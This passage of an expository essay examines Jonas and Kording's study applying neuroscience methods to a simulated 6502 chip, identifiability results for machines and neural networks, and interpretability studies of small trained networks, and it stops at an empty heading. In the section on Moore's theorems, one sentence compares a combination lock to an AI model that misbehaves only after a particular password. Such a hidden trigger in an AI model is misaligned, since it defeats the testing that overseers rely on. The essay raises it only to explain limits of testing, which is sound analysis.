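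Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, tells a similar story about brain research. One researcher measures voltages all over a computer's circuit board, and another builds a camera that shows which parts heat up during which tasks. A third pushes an electrode into the processor and finds a spot with a broad receptive field for certain numbers, which is really part of a circuit that handles one binary digit. A fourth collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and concludes that the video card is necessary for video. Some of this work is useful, since comparing 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers lets the researchers diagnose the fault in other machines. But none of them could use the results to build a computer. Brown concludes that neuroscience needs a shared theory of how the brain's elements work together, as electrical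 engineers have in circuit theory.

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out the analyses in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, whereas Lazebnik and Brown wrote stories and chose the outcomes.

### The chip, the games and the standard for success

The MOS 6502 is an 8-bit processor from 1975. It ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari 2600 games console. A group called Visual6502 had already mapped the chip by a process very like connectomics. They dissolved its casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 overlapping tiles, and traced the wires with software and hand labelling. This produced a complete wiring diagram of 3,510 transistors, plus another 1,018 that the group inferred from the layout and that hold wires at a high voltage by default.

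Each of the 3,510 transistors is a switch with three terminals. When the voltage at one terminal, the gate, is high, current can flow between the other two. Since every switch follows the same rule, the wiring diagram is enough to simulate the chip exactly. Jonas and Kording's simulation recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second.

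The three behaviours studied were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played them, because the simulator ran at only 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with about a million on the real chip, and no one had yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick. The recordings therefore show each game starting up and running without player input for 10 seconds of game time.

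Jonas and Kording also had to decide what would count as understanding the chip. They considered Lazebnik's criterion, whether one could fix a broken specimen, and a stricter one, whether one could replace a part with a synthetic substitute. In the end they used the account that computer science students learn, which is a hierarchy:

- The whole chip repeats one cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out, and fetches the next.
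- A decoder turns each instruction into electrical signals that switch on the parts it needs. Registers store one byte (eight binary digits, or bits) each. An arithmetic logic unit adds, subtracts and so on, and the result goes back to a register or to memory.
- The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, built from one-bit adders that each add two bits and pass on a carry.
- Each one-bit adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

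A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. In chips of this type, the output wire stays at a high voltage unless current can drain from it to ground through two transistors in a row, so the output falls to 0 only when both transistors are on.

A method would succeed, by this standard, if it led a researcher towards the hierarchy.

### What they learned from the wiring and from lesions

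Jonas and Kording first analysed the chip's wiring diagram. They had already written a program that sorts neurons into types by which neurons they connect to and at what distance. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) had applied it to the part of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers. The program grouped the transistors into types that a computer architect would recognise. One type held the chip's stored bits from one clock tick to the next. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and the reverse. Another controlled whether the three registers took in data from a shared set of wires or put data onto it.

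The 2014 paper presents this as a success. In 2017 the same two researchers called it "superficially impressive" and pointed out that the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the types the program found reflect a mixture of local and global features of the circuit. Their criticism seems slightly harsh, since a transistor's role does depend on its connections, and the clusters matched real roles. But the program only grouped the transistors. The researchers knew what each group did because they had the original schematics, and they had chosen a region whose structure they already knew. A neuroscientist with the same clusters and no schematics would know that the groups existed but not that one of them stored data.

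Jonas and Kording next simulated lesions by disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors, this had no effect on any game. Disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who found the last group in a brain might well mistake them for cells dedicated to a single game, such as Donkey Kong.

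No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong. The chip's designers finished work years before the game existed, and each transistor plays a small part in some general operation such as adding. The NAND gate described earlier shows how a transistor can still appear specific to a game. Jonas and Kording damaged transistors by forcing them permanently on rather than removing them. If one of the gate's two transistors is stuck on, the output becomes the opposite of the other input. This is wrong in only one of the four possible cases, when the stuck transistor's input is 0 and the other input is 1. A game will still start normally if its start-up code never produces that combination or never uses the result. The lesion's effect therefore depends on the program as well as the transistor. It also depends on the type of damage, since removing the transistor would leave the output permanently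 at 1, which is wrong only when both inputs are 1.

### What they learned from recordings

To treat the chip like a brain, Jonas and Kording counted a "spike" each time a transistor switched from off to on. They plotted each transistor's recent spike rate against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Some of these had a single preferred level and others had more complicated curves, and Jonas and Kording sorted them by eye into "simple" and "complex".

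*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* shows five transistors whose activity varies with pixel brightness, but none has a direct role in setting that brightness. Brightness and activity probably change together because different stages of a game involve different pictures and different computations. Under Weichwald and colleagues' rules, too, this correlation would not show that the transistors affect brightness, because brightness here is an output of the chip and not a stimulus.

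Jonas and Kording next took 64 transistors with roughly average spike rates and noted which of them fired together at each moment in the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. The transistors did not act independently, although most pairs showed very little correlation. Scrambling the data to break any link between transistors greatly changed how often large groups fired at once. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlation and strong collective patterns in the retina, and have hoped to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip produces much the same statistics, even though its transistors interact in a very simple way.

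Brain researchers who can't record single cells often measure the average activity of a small region. Jonas and Kording imitated this by adding up the switching in several areas of the chip and smoothing the result. Each area had its own rhythms. The strength of the fluctuations also fell with frequency roughly as a power law, meaning that each doubling of the frequency reduced it by about the same factor. Jonas and Kording had expected much sharper peaks. Some researchers take a power law in brain activity as a sign of "self-organised criticality", a state in which a system keeps itself balanced between order and disorder, but a processor is probably not in such a state. The rhythms do reflect the chip's repeated operations, but their particular frequencies and locations are by-products that reveal little about how information moves.

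They used the same regional averages to look for causal influences, with a method called Granger causality. It asks whether the past of one signal, *X*, helps to predict another, *Y*, beyond what *Y*'s own past can do. The researcher fits two models:

*Y*ₜ = *a*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *a*ₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + error

*Y*ₜ = *c*₁*Y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *c*ₚ*Y*ₜ₋ₚ + *b*₁*X*ₜ₋₁ + … + *b*ₚ*X*ₜ₋ₚ + error

If the second model's errors are clearly smaller, *X* "Granger-causes" *Y*. Jonas and Kording used 20 past steps and a version of the method that also accounts for the other recorded regions. The five regions were two parts of the decoder, the registers, the accumulator (the register that receives the results of arithmetic), and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero.

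Several of the arrows were right. The decoder does affect the status bits, and the registers do affect the accumulator. Others were wrong or misleading. In Donkey Kong, one part of the decoder appeared to influence the other, although the two work independently. Both were probably following the same stream of instructions, and one tended to switch slightly before the other. In Pitfall, there was no arrow from the accumulator to the registers, although the accumulator can affect them. That result is harder to judge than Jonas and Kording suggest. If Pitfall's code rarely copied anything from the accumulator during the brief recording, the missing arrow would accurately describe the activity recorded, even though the chip can send data that way.

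Finally, they analysed all 3,510 transistors together, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a few shared signals:

*x*ᵢ(*t*) ≈ *w*ᵢ₁*h*₁(*t*) + … + *w*ᵢ₆*h*₆(*t*)

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the activity of transistor *i* at time *t*, the six *h*'s are the shared signals, and no number may be negative, so the signals can only add to one another. Jonas and Kording tried different numbers of signals and kept six because the results were easiest to interpret. They compared these six with 25 of the chip's internal signals, whose purposes they knew. Two of the six matched the two phases of the clock that synchronizes the chip, and a third matched the wire that determines whether the chip reads from or writes to memory.

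These are real features of the chip, and an engineer would want to know about both. But Jonas and Kording could name the signals only because they had a list of 25 candidates to compare them with. Even a variable that the system certainly uses may explain little. For example, the clock coordinates everything on the chip, but knowing that it exists isn't enough to work out what the chip is computing.

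### What exactly failed

Jonas and Kording's methods found real structure: transistors with similar roles, the clock, the read-write line and some true influences between regions. None of the analyses identified an adder or revealed that the chip fetches and executes instructions. The results also didn't show how small circuits combine into larger ones, which was the description Jonas and Kording were looking for.

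The researchers had a perfect wiring diagram of the chip and noise-free recordings of every part, and they could disable any part they liked, so poor measurements can't explain the failure. Neuroscientists hope to have something similar for a brain one day. If the same analyses fail even with data this good, better recordings alone won't be enough.

The wiring diagram did contain the information, however, and an engineer who knows what an adder looks like could find one there without recording anything. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that they could have searched for adders if they had known processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a paper on AI design, concludes that the study lacked "not data but a prior theory" of which structures do which jobs. But the data were limited too. The recordings covered every transistor, but very little of what the chip can do, since they came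 from three games starting up. Jonas and Kording say that this narrow range left many aspects of the computation out of the data. Besides theory, they suggest experiments that isolate one operation, and methods of analysis that look for hierarchy or combine data from several different processors.

The researchers also judged for themselves that the methods had failed. They had no numerical measure of understanding, and they didn't test how much people who had never studied processors could work out from the data. In the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, the neural computation researcher Michael Lewicki agreed that a circuit's function is hard to deduce from its components. But he thought one attempt couldn't show what a whole field could do over decades with specialised tools and theories. Astronomers had catalogued the planets' movements long before Kepler found the laws describing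 them and Newton explained those laws.

### Was the test fair?

Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop before publication, and the audience was divided, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). Some people told him they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others said he was attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thought the paper expressed something that most thoughtful colleagues believed but had not said aloud.

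The most common complaint was that a chip is not a brain. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain has spare circuits that can take over when others fail, it varies its response to the same situation, and it rewires itself whenever it learns. A small team designed the 6502, whereas evolution shaped the brain over millions of years. Sejnowski saw no reason to expect that methods suited to one would work on the other.

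Jonas and Kording accept nearly all of these differences, but reply that most of them should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor where the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it has no randomness, and its size is closer to that of a worm's nervous system than a mouse's. If the methods fail on the chip, they ask, why expect them to work on a brain? This is Lazebnik's argument again, and it assumes that the chip is simpler in the respects that matter to the method. A method that relies on a feature of brains that the chip lacks could fail on the chip and still work on a brain.

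The chip differs from the brain in having a single arithmetic unit, and this difference probably does matter to the method. The unit might move a barrel at one moment and update the score at the next. A transistor in it has no lasting connection with either, so there is little point in looking for its tuning to anything on the screen. Many neurons in V1, by contrast, handle the same patch of the visual field for years. A reader of SelfAwarePatterns' *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2017), a blog post about the study, made a similar point about lesions. When an ordinary computer simulates a neural network, it works through the units one after another on the same hardware, so a broken transistor could disturb every unit. The nearest equivalent in an animal would be to delete a gene from all its neurons.

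The study is weak evidence that these methods fail on brains. It is much better evidence that finding tuning curves, regional rhythms, power laws or weak pairwise correlations in a brain is not enough to show that they matter there, because all of them appeared in a chip where they had little to do with how it works. This narrower conclusion holds however different brains and chips may be.

The blog post's own objection was that the experiment tested the wrong level. A game is software, and the chip is a general-purpose machine that runs it. On this view, testing whether a broken transistor stops Donkey Kong is like testing whether a brain injury stops a person playing Donkey Kong, when a neurologist would test vision, speech or movement. A fair experiment would test which transistors the chip needs to add, compare or store a number. SelfAwarePatterns added that damage to a particular brain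 region very often causes a specific loss, which one would not expect if the brain were a general-purpose computer running separate software.

Jonas answered that nobody can be sure the brain lacks a large software-like layer. That is true, but it doesn't explain the specific losses. A better reply, given in the paper, is that locating a function is only a first step towards knowing how the system performs it. Removing the console's entire graphics chip would show that graphics depend on it, but not how the chip works.

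The choice of behaviour was a more serious limitation, as Jonas and Kording mostly concede. They judged each lesion by whether a game still drew its first frame, which is a much cruder measure than errors in arithmetic. They say lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had done the same arithmetic operation at every step. If it had run a program that only adds pairs of numbers, for example, damage to the one-bit adder for the eights place would typically have made totals wrong by 8. A researcher who saw enough such errors could have worked out that the chip adds in binary, one place at a time.

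Jonas and Kording left such programs for the future, and remarked that experimenters can't run custom code on an animal. But experimenters can choose what an animal sees and hears. Hubel and Wiesel found their cells with carefully placed slits of light, and Julesz isolated depth perception with random dots. The games ran without a player, so there was no stimulus to vary or randomise, and the study did not test recordings under the conditions in which they are most informative. Jonas and Kording reply that most behaviours, even the simple ones used in laboratories, still engage attention, memory and several senses together, and that isolating a single operation in a brain is extremely difficult or impossible. That seems too pessimistic for vision at the level of the retina or V1, but it may be right for decisions or language.

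Jonas and Kording also never stimulated small groups of transistors to observe the output, as Benster points out in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article from Stanford's neuroscience institute. Someone who stimulated a single transistor would quickly learn that it is a switch. By stimulating a handful, they could identify the logic gates, then circuits such as adders, and with the wiring diagram they might work out the full hierarchy. Benster's example from biology is a 2018 experiment by Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues on larval zebrafish, which swim to hold their position when stripes move beneath them. After imaging nearly the whole brain, the experimenters destroyed small groups of cells whose activity had followed the swimming. The effects varied widely, and damage to one area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. They also stimulated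 chosen groups of neurons and mapped which others became active.

Benster's procedure would work on the chip, partly because engineers built the chip from small modules with clear boundaries and because the person using the procedure would recognise an adder. Benster acknowledges that the brain's modules are unknown and that the brain may not have a hierarchy of this kind.

The remaining objection is that the experiment attacks a straw man, because real neuroscientists don't apply a list of standard techniques without a hypothesis. Jonas and Kording describe their own work as a check on the "naïve use" of these techniques. *Donkey Kong's Legacy* (Bruder 2021), a study of the experiment by a researcher of scientific practice, goes further and calls it "a clever hoax" that Jonas and Kording were sure would fail. Bruder also doubts that games are a neutral choice of "naturalistic" behaviour,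 and suggests that researchers picked them because they had grown up with them. The failure still counts if it was expected, but the expectation meant that Jonas and Kording had no reason to run another experiment after finding the clock, as real investigators would have done.

Even so, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" challenged a view that people held. When it was written, large projects to record and map whole brains were attracting a great deal of money, often on the assumption that understanding would follow from the data. Jonas told Science News that the results should caution against collecting big datasets without theories that someone could confirm or refute, though he did not think the datasets were useless. But testing a hypothesis is easier than finding one, and as the paper points out, the number of possible models of the brain is enormous. Someone may guess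 the right model and confirm it by experiment if the brain is simple enough, but otherwise guessing may never find it.

### Trained networks as a better test

Jonas and Kording wanted other researchers to test new methods on processors. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, agrees that neuroscientists should test their tools but proposes using artificial neural networks instead. These networks are as open to inspection as the simulated chip, and they resemble brains in ways that the chip does not. Their units work in parallel, they acquire their abilities by training, and their activations can help predict those of real neurons.

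Lindsay's argument requires the network to meet the method's assumptions, but not to work like a brain. A good method should show whether two animals of different species solve a task in the same way, so it should also apply to a network. This requirement rules out some of the analyses that Jonas and Kording used. Most artificial networks have no natural rhythms or regional field potentials, and because they have no noise of their own, it would be hard to study how noise is shared between units. A researcher could add noise, but the results would depend on how they added it.

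The drawback is that nobody knows how a trained network works either, so there is no ground truth. Lindsay counts this as an advantage, because a researcher who knows the right answer may credit the method with finding it when prior knowledge had guided the choices. In the microprocessor study, for example, Jonas and Kording kept six components because six were easiest to interpret, compared them with 25 signals they already knew, and showed the clearest matches. They were not misled, since they were arguing that the methods fall short, but someone trying to promote the method could have presented the same result as a success. Test systems with tidy, known answers also favour methods that look for the kind of answer people already expect.

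Lindsay proposes "experimentally-validated understanding" as a substitute for ground truth. The researcher applies a method, derives a hypothesis about how the network works, and intervenes on the network to test it. The result gets one of four grades. The lowest is for a null or uninterpretable result, the second for one that gives some intuition but is too vague to act on, the third for one that suggests a definite experiment, and the highest for one whose experiment confirms the hypothesis. Most of the microprocessor results would fall in the lowest two grades. The match with the clock might do better, because it suggests the experiment of stopping the clock to see whether everything else stops.

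Lindsay's worked example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in images with various kinds of noise. The researcher uses demixed principal component analysis to try to separate a layer's activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. If they can't be separated, the outcome is inconclusive. Otherwise, the researcher removes the noise patterns from the layer's activity and runs the rest of the network. Accuracy should rise if those patterns represent noise and have no role in recognising digits.

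Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, so that they don't report only their successes. There is already some evidence that such tests can call neuroscientists' habits into question. In several studies of trained networks, strongly tuned units mattered much less to performance than the field's long attention to tuning would suggest, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance.

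Intervention is a much harder test than fitting recordings, but passing it does not establish what the mechanism is. In the digit example, a rise in accuracy would confirm that the network can identify digits without the patterns the researcher removed. Two networks that identify digits in quite different ways could both show that rise.

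## When does a system's behaviour determine what is inside it?

Suppose two networks each take two numbers, *a* and *b*, and output their sum. Network 1 has two hidden units (units between the input and the output) with activations *a* and *b*, and it adds them. Network 2 has two hidden units with activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and it outputs only the first. Both networks give the same output for every pair of numbers, so input-output data can't show which network produced it.

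Measurements from inside would look quite different. The table takes *a* = 3 and *b* = 1.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of the hidden units | 3 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Output after a lesion to the first unit | 1 | 0 |
| Output after a lesion to the second unit | 3 | 4 |

Both units contribute to the sum in Network 1, but only one does in Network 2. The tuning curves also differ, since only Network 1 has a unit that responds to *a* alone. A decoder could recover *a* − *b* from either network, although neither network uses it. In Network 2, the unit that doesn't contribute to the sum encodes this difference, while in Network 1 it is encoded only jointly by the two units that produce the sum.

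A feature of a system is identifiable if the available data determine it, so that no rival account fits equally well. The hidden units in this example are not identifiable from input-output data, but one recording or one lesion would distinguish Network 1 from Network 2. More input-output data would reduce any noise, but both networks would still fit perfectly. The energy model of complex cells had the same problem, because many pairs of filters give the same *a*² + *b*².

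Identifiability also depends on which candidates the researcher considers. If any network is allowed, a third one, whose single hidden unit computes *a* + *b*, fits as well as the other two. A researcher who always prefers the simplest explanation would choose it, and would be wrong whether the real system was Network 1 or Network 2.

### What input-output experiments cannot settle

Edward Moore proved general results of this kind in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) for machines with a finite number of internal states. At each step the experimenter supplies an input, which together with the machine's current state determines its next state. The experimenter sees only the output that each state produces.

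A lamp with a push button is a machine with two states, on and off. Another lamp might cycle through four states, on-1, off-1, on-2 and off-2, yet respond to button presses exactly as the first does. Moore showed that if a machine can get from any state to any other, merging such duplicate states leaves a smallest machine that is unique apart from the names of its states. Complete input-output data therefore identify the smallest machine that would behave in the observed way. The real machine may have more states, since neither evolution nor training reliably removes redundant ones.

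Nobody can collect complete data anyway. Moore also proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is a different machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another. For example, 1,000 presses of a switch can't distinguish a normal lamp from one that permanently stops working after the 1,000th press. Knowing an upper limit on the number of states leaves only finitely many possible machines, but the experiment that separates them can be too long to run. A combination lock with a ten-digit code needs only about a dozen states, yet someone who can't see inside may have to try ten billion codes. A tester would face the same difficulty with an AI model that misbehaves only after a particular password.

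Rudolf Kalman studied systems whose internal state varies continuously, in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963). In a linear system, a list of hidden quantities **x** changes from step to step according to

**x**ₜ₊₁ = *A***x**ₜ + *B***u**ₜ

**y**ₜ = *C***x**ₜ

where **u** is the input, **y** is the output, and *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of fixed numbers. Some hidden quantities leave no trace in input-output data, either because the input can't influence them or because they never affect the output, like *a* − *b* in Network 2. A system without any of these is called minimal. Kalman proved that if two minimal systems have the same input-output behaviour, they have the same number of hidden quantities and differ only by a change of internal coordinates. That is, each hidden quantity in one system is a fixed weighted sum of the hidden quantities in the other.

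A change of coordinates may sound like a technicality, but it can alter the whole wiring diagram. Suppose a system has two hidden quantities, *p* and *q*, and outputs *p* + *q*:

*p*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*p*ₜ + *u*ₜ

*q*ₜ₊₁ = 0.5*q*ₜ + *u*ₜ

Now build another system whose hidden quantities are the sum, *s* = *p* + *q*, and the difference, *d* = *p* − *q*, and which outputs *s*:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = 0.7*s*ₜ + 0.2*d*ₜ + 2*u*ₜ

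*d*ₜ₊₁ = 0.2*s*ₜ + 0.7*d*ₜ

The original system has two independent parts that both receive the input and fade at their own rates. In the new system, only one part receives the input, and the two parts influence each other. Given the same input, the two systems always produce the same output. Input-output data can still establish that there are at least two hidden quantities, and that the response to a brief input has one component that keeps 90% of its size at each step and another that keeps 50%.

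### When outputs do fix the weights

This freedom to mix the hidden quantities largely disappears when units are nonlinear. Many artificial networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the hidden units used ReLU, Network 1 would output max(0, *a*) + max(0, *b*), and Network 2 would output max(0, *a* + *b*). For *a* = 3 and *b* = −1, the outputs are 3 and 2, so a single input is enough to tell the networks apart.

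A graph of the output also has creases, where the slope suddenly changes. Network 1's creases lie along the lines *a* = 0 and *b* = 0, and Network 2's lies along *a* + *b* = 0. Each crease marks the inputs at which a hidden unit switches on, so its position depends on that unit's weights. Creases from the first layer are straight. Those from later layers bend where they cross a crease from an earlier layer, and the size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used these creases to prove that the complete input-output map of many ReLU networks determines the number of layers, the number of units and all the weights, apart from two kinds of change that don't affect the output. The units in a layer can be reordered, or a unit's incoming weights and bias can be doubled and its outgoing weights halved.

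Charles Fefferman had already proved a similar theorem, in *Reconstructing a Neural Net from Its Output* (1994), for networks that use the smooth S-shaped function tanh. In these networks, the trivial changes are reordering the units and reversing the signs of everything going into and out of a unit, which has no effect because tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). These changes alone give a layer of ten units about 3.7 billion equivalent sets of weights. This ambiguity doesn't matter, because all of them describe the same parts doing the same things under different labels.

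The theorems rest on assumptions that seldom hold outside mathematics.

| Assumption | For a brain | For an AI model tested from outside |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher knows the form of the network | Fails: real neurons have internal dynamics, feedback and chemical signals | Holds for the developer, and often only roughly for others |
| The outputs are exact | Fails: the same stimulus gives different responses | Fails if the tester sees only sampled text |
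| The inputs are unlimited or well chosen | Fails: sessions are short, and the animal learns during them | Testers can choose inputs, but only a tiny fraction of those possible |

The assumption about inputs is the most serious one for AI testing, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of just 20 tokens, far too many to test. Neither theorem covers transformers. Exactness matters because a unit with a very small outgoing weight can have an effect on the output that is too small to measure, so two networks can have nearly the same outputs and quite different weights. Rolnick and Körding hoped that their ideas might eventually help neuroscientists, who can record the output of some circuits without recording the cells that feed them. But they acknowledge that their method fails if noise is added to the outputs, and the outputs of brain circuits are naturally noisy.

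Even when the assumptions hold, both theorems exclude some special sets of weights, and Network 2 has one of these sets. Its *a* − *b* unit has an outgoing weight of exactly zero, so it can't affect the output, whatever its nonlinearity. Exact zeros are unlikely to arise by chance, but Rolnick and Körding describe a less contrived exception. If one unit is off whenever an earlier unit is on, the weight between them never affects the output, so no input-output experiment can measure it.

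An AI developer already has the weights, so the theorems would recover nothing new, and the learned procedure would still need explaining.

### One rhythm from many circuits

A model of the neurons that control a crab's stomach shows how hard it can be to infer a circuit's properties from its activity. About 30 neurons drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters, and some of them fire in a repeating three-part rhythm. In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit. The versions differed in the strength of their synapses and the quantities of their ion channels, the pores through which charge enters and leaves a cell. About 450,000 of them, or 2%, produced a rhythm that met criteria taken from real animals. Some of these had almost indistinguishable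 rhythms even though a synapse or type of channel that was strong in one was weak in another.

The models show that ambiguity can remain even when every neuron is recorded. The rhythm includes the activity of all three model cells, yet it doesn't determine the strengths of their connections. This ambiguity is milder than Moore's or Kalman's because the models match only approximately and under one set of conditions. Changing the conditions can reveal differences between circuits that normally look alike. In *Robustness of a Rhythmic Circuit to Short- and Long-Term Temperature Changes* (2012), Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues heated the circuits of real crabs. Below 23°C the cells kept much the same relative timing in every animal, but at higher temperatures the timing varied more from crab to crab, probably because their circuits were already different.

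### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have looked for the same kind of ambiguity in trained networks, where they can read every weight. Much of this work uses modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, so 8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks they mainly analysed all represent each number as a point on a circle, and all reached perfect accuracy, but they concluded that these networks used at least two algorithms.

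The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, like moving an hour hand forward. This requires multiplication, which the network can do with attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points, which falls inside the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, the pairs that add up to 4 include 1 and 3, 0 and 4, and 6 and 10. The midpoints of all these pairs lie on the straight line through 2 and 8. Every other total has its own line, so the network can find the total by working out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their total. For example, 5 and 11 (total 4) have the same midpoint as 1 and 7 (total 8). The networks compensate by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on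 each.

A network gives every candidate answer *c* a score and chooses the highest. If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two algorithms give these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The Clock and Pizza scores are both highest when *c* is the correct total, but the Pizza scores also shrink as *a* and *b* get further apart on the circle. An observer therefore needs the scores, not just the answers, to tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. Whether behaviour identifies an algorithm can therefore depend on how much of the output counts as behaviour.

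Two later papers dispute that there are two algorithms at all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, regard the Clock and the Pizza as versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and by 13. Only 10, for example, leaves remainders of 3 and 10 respectively. In the networks, each group of units likewise narrows the total down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every set. The sets are approximate, and a network needs only a few groups because the number required grows with the logarithm of the size of the clock. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are like two programs that carry out the same algorithm but store their data differently.

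In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 networks of each design and also examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the inputs to a group of related units formed the same flat disc, which is the Pizza's midpoint pattern. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. A network that received *a* and *b* through separate channels instead learned a doughnut-shaped surface called a torus. But the disc is a flattened version of this torus, so the researchers count both as members of one family.

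The later work has better evidence about what the Clock networks represent, because it examined whole groups of units in many networks, including a published one. But it covers only modular addition, and Zhong and colleagues had measured a real difference in how strongly their two networks' scores depended on *a* − *b*. Everyone agrees on what the networks compute, and every weight is available. The remaining disagreement is about how much two procedures can differ and still count as the same algorithm, which Marr's three levels don't settle.

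### Is there only one explanation of a known network?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards in interpretability single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logical operations compute XOR, including "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

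They first listed the network's circuits, meaning subsets of its units and connections, and kept the 85 that gave every correct answer on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the units in each circuit as logical operations consistent with the units' activity, and found an average of 536 per circuit.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could act as each algorithm's internal variables. Changing the units' activity had to alter the output exactly as changing the variable would alter the algorithm's result. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

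When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Preferring the sparsest circuit still did not narrow the choice to one.

The weights describe the network completely at a low level, so these numbers mean only that the simplified account of it isn't unique. XOR makes simplified accounts unusually easy to find because they have to be right for only four combinations of inputs. The circuit test is also lenient, since a circuit can work on its own even if the full network doesn't rely on it.

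Similar results have started to appear in language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small models two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with values from the simpler question about the hero, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the preference. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. The study was small, and Yavuz measured the effects of these separate subsets using the models' scores, without checking the text the models would write.

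*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical standards for the field, distinguishes "underspecification", where the data fit several explanations equally well (as with Network 1 and Network 2), from "overdetermination", where the system really does contain several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. The remedy for underspecification is to restrict which explanations are admissible, for example by limiting their complexity. Overdetermination calls for more probing questions, usually through targeted interventions. Yavuz's separate subsets look more like overdetermination, in which case it is a mistake to ask for *the* set of neurons responsible.

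Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that circuits and algorithms don't match one to one, and ask whether two networks share an algorithm without having to identify it. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so they generate a sample by altering parts of each network that don't affect the task. They then check whether internal activity differs more between the two original networks than between altered versions of the same network. The resulting score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the comparison can't distinguish the two networks.

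Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high against one another. The four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 against one another, but 0.01 against the two that count. Sun and Toneva then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on a grammatical task that, according to earlier studies, the two families solve differently. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although a few pairs from different families scored higher for unknown reasons.

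The method treats two sets of activity as alike if a weighted sum can convert each into the other, so it ignores exactly the changes of coordinates that Kalman described. The system with independent parts *p* and *q* would look identical to the one with interacting parts *s* and *d*. The method is therefore suitable for studying what information a network holds at each stage, but not for finding out which parts influence which.

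### When the ambiguity is harmless

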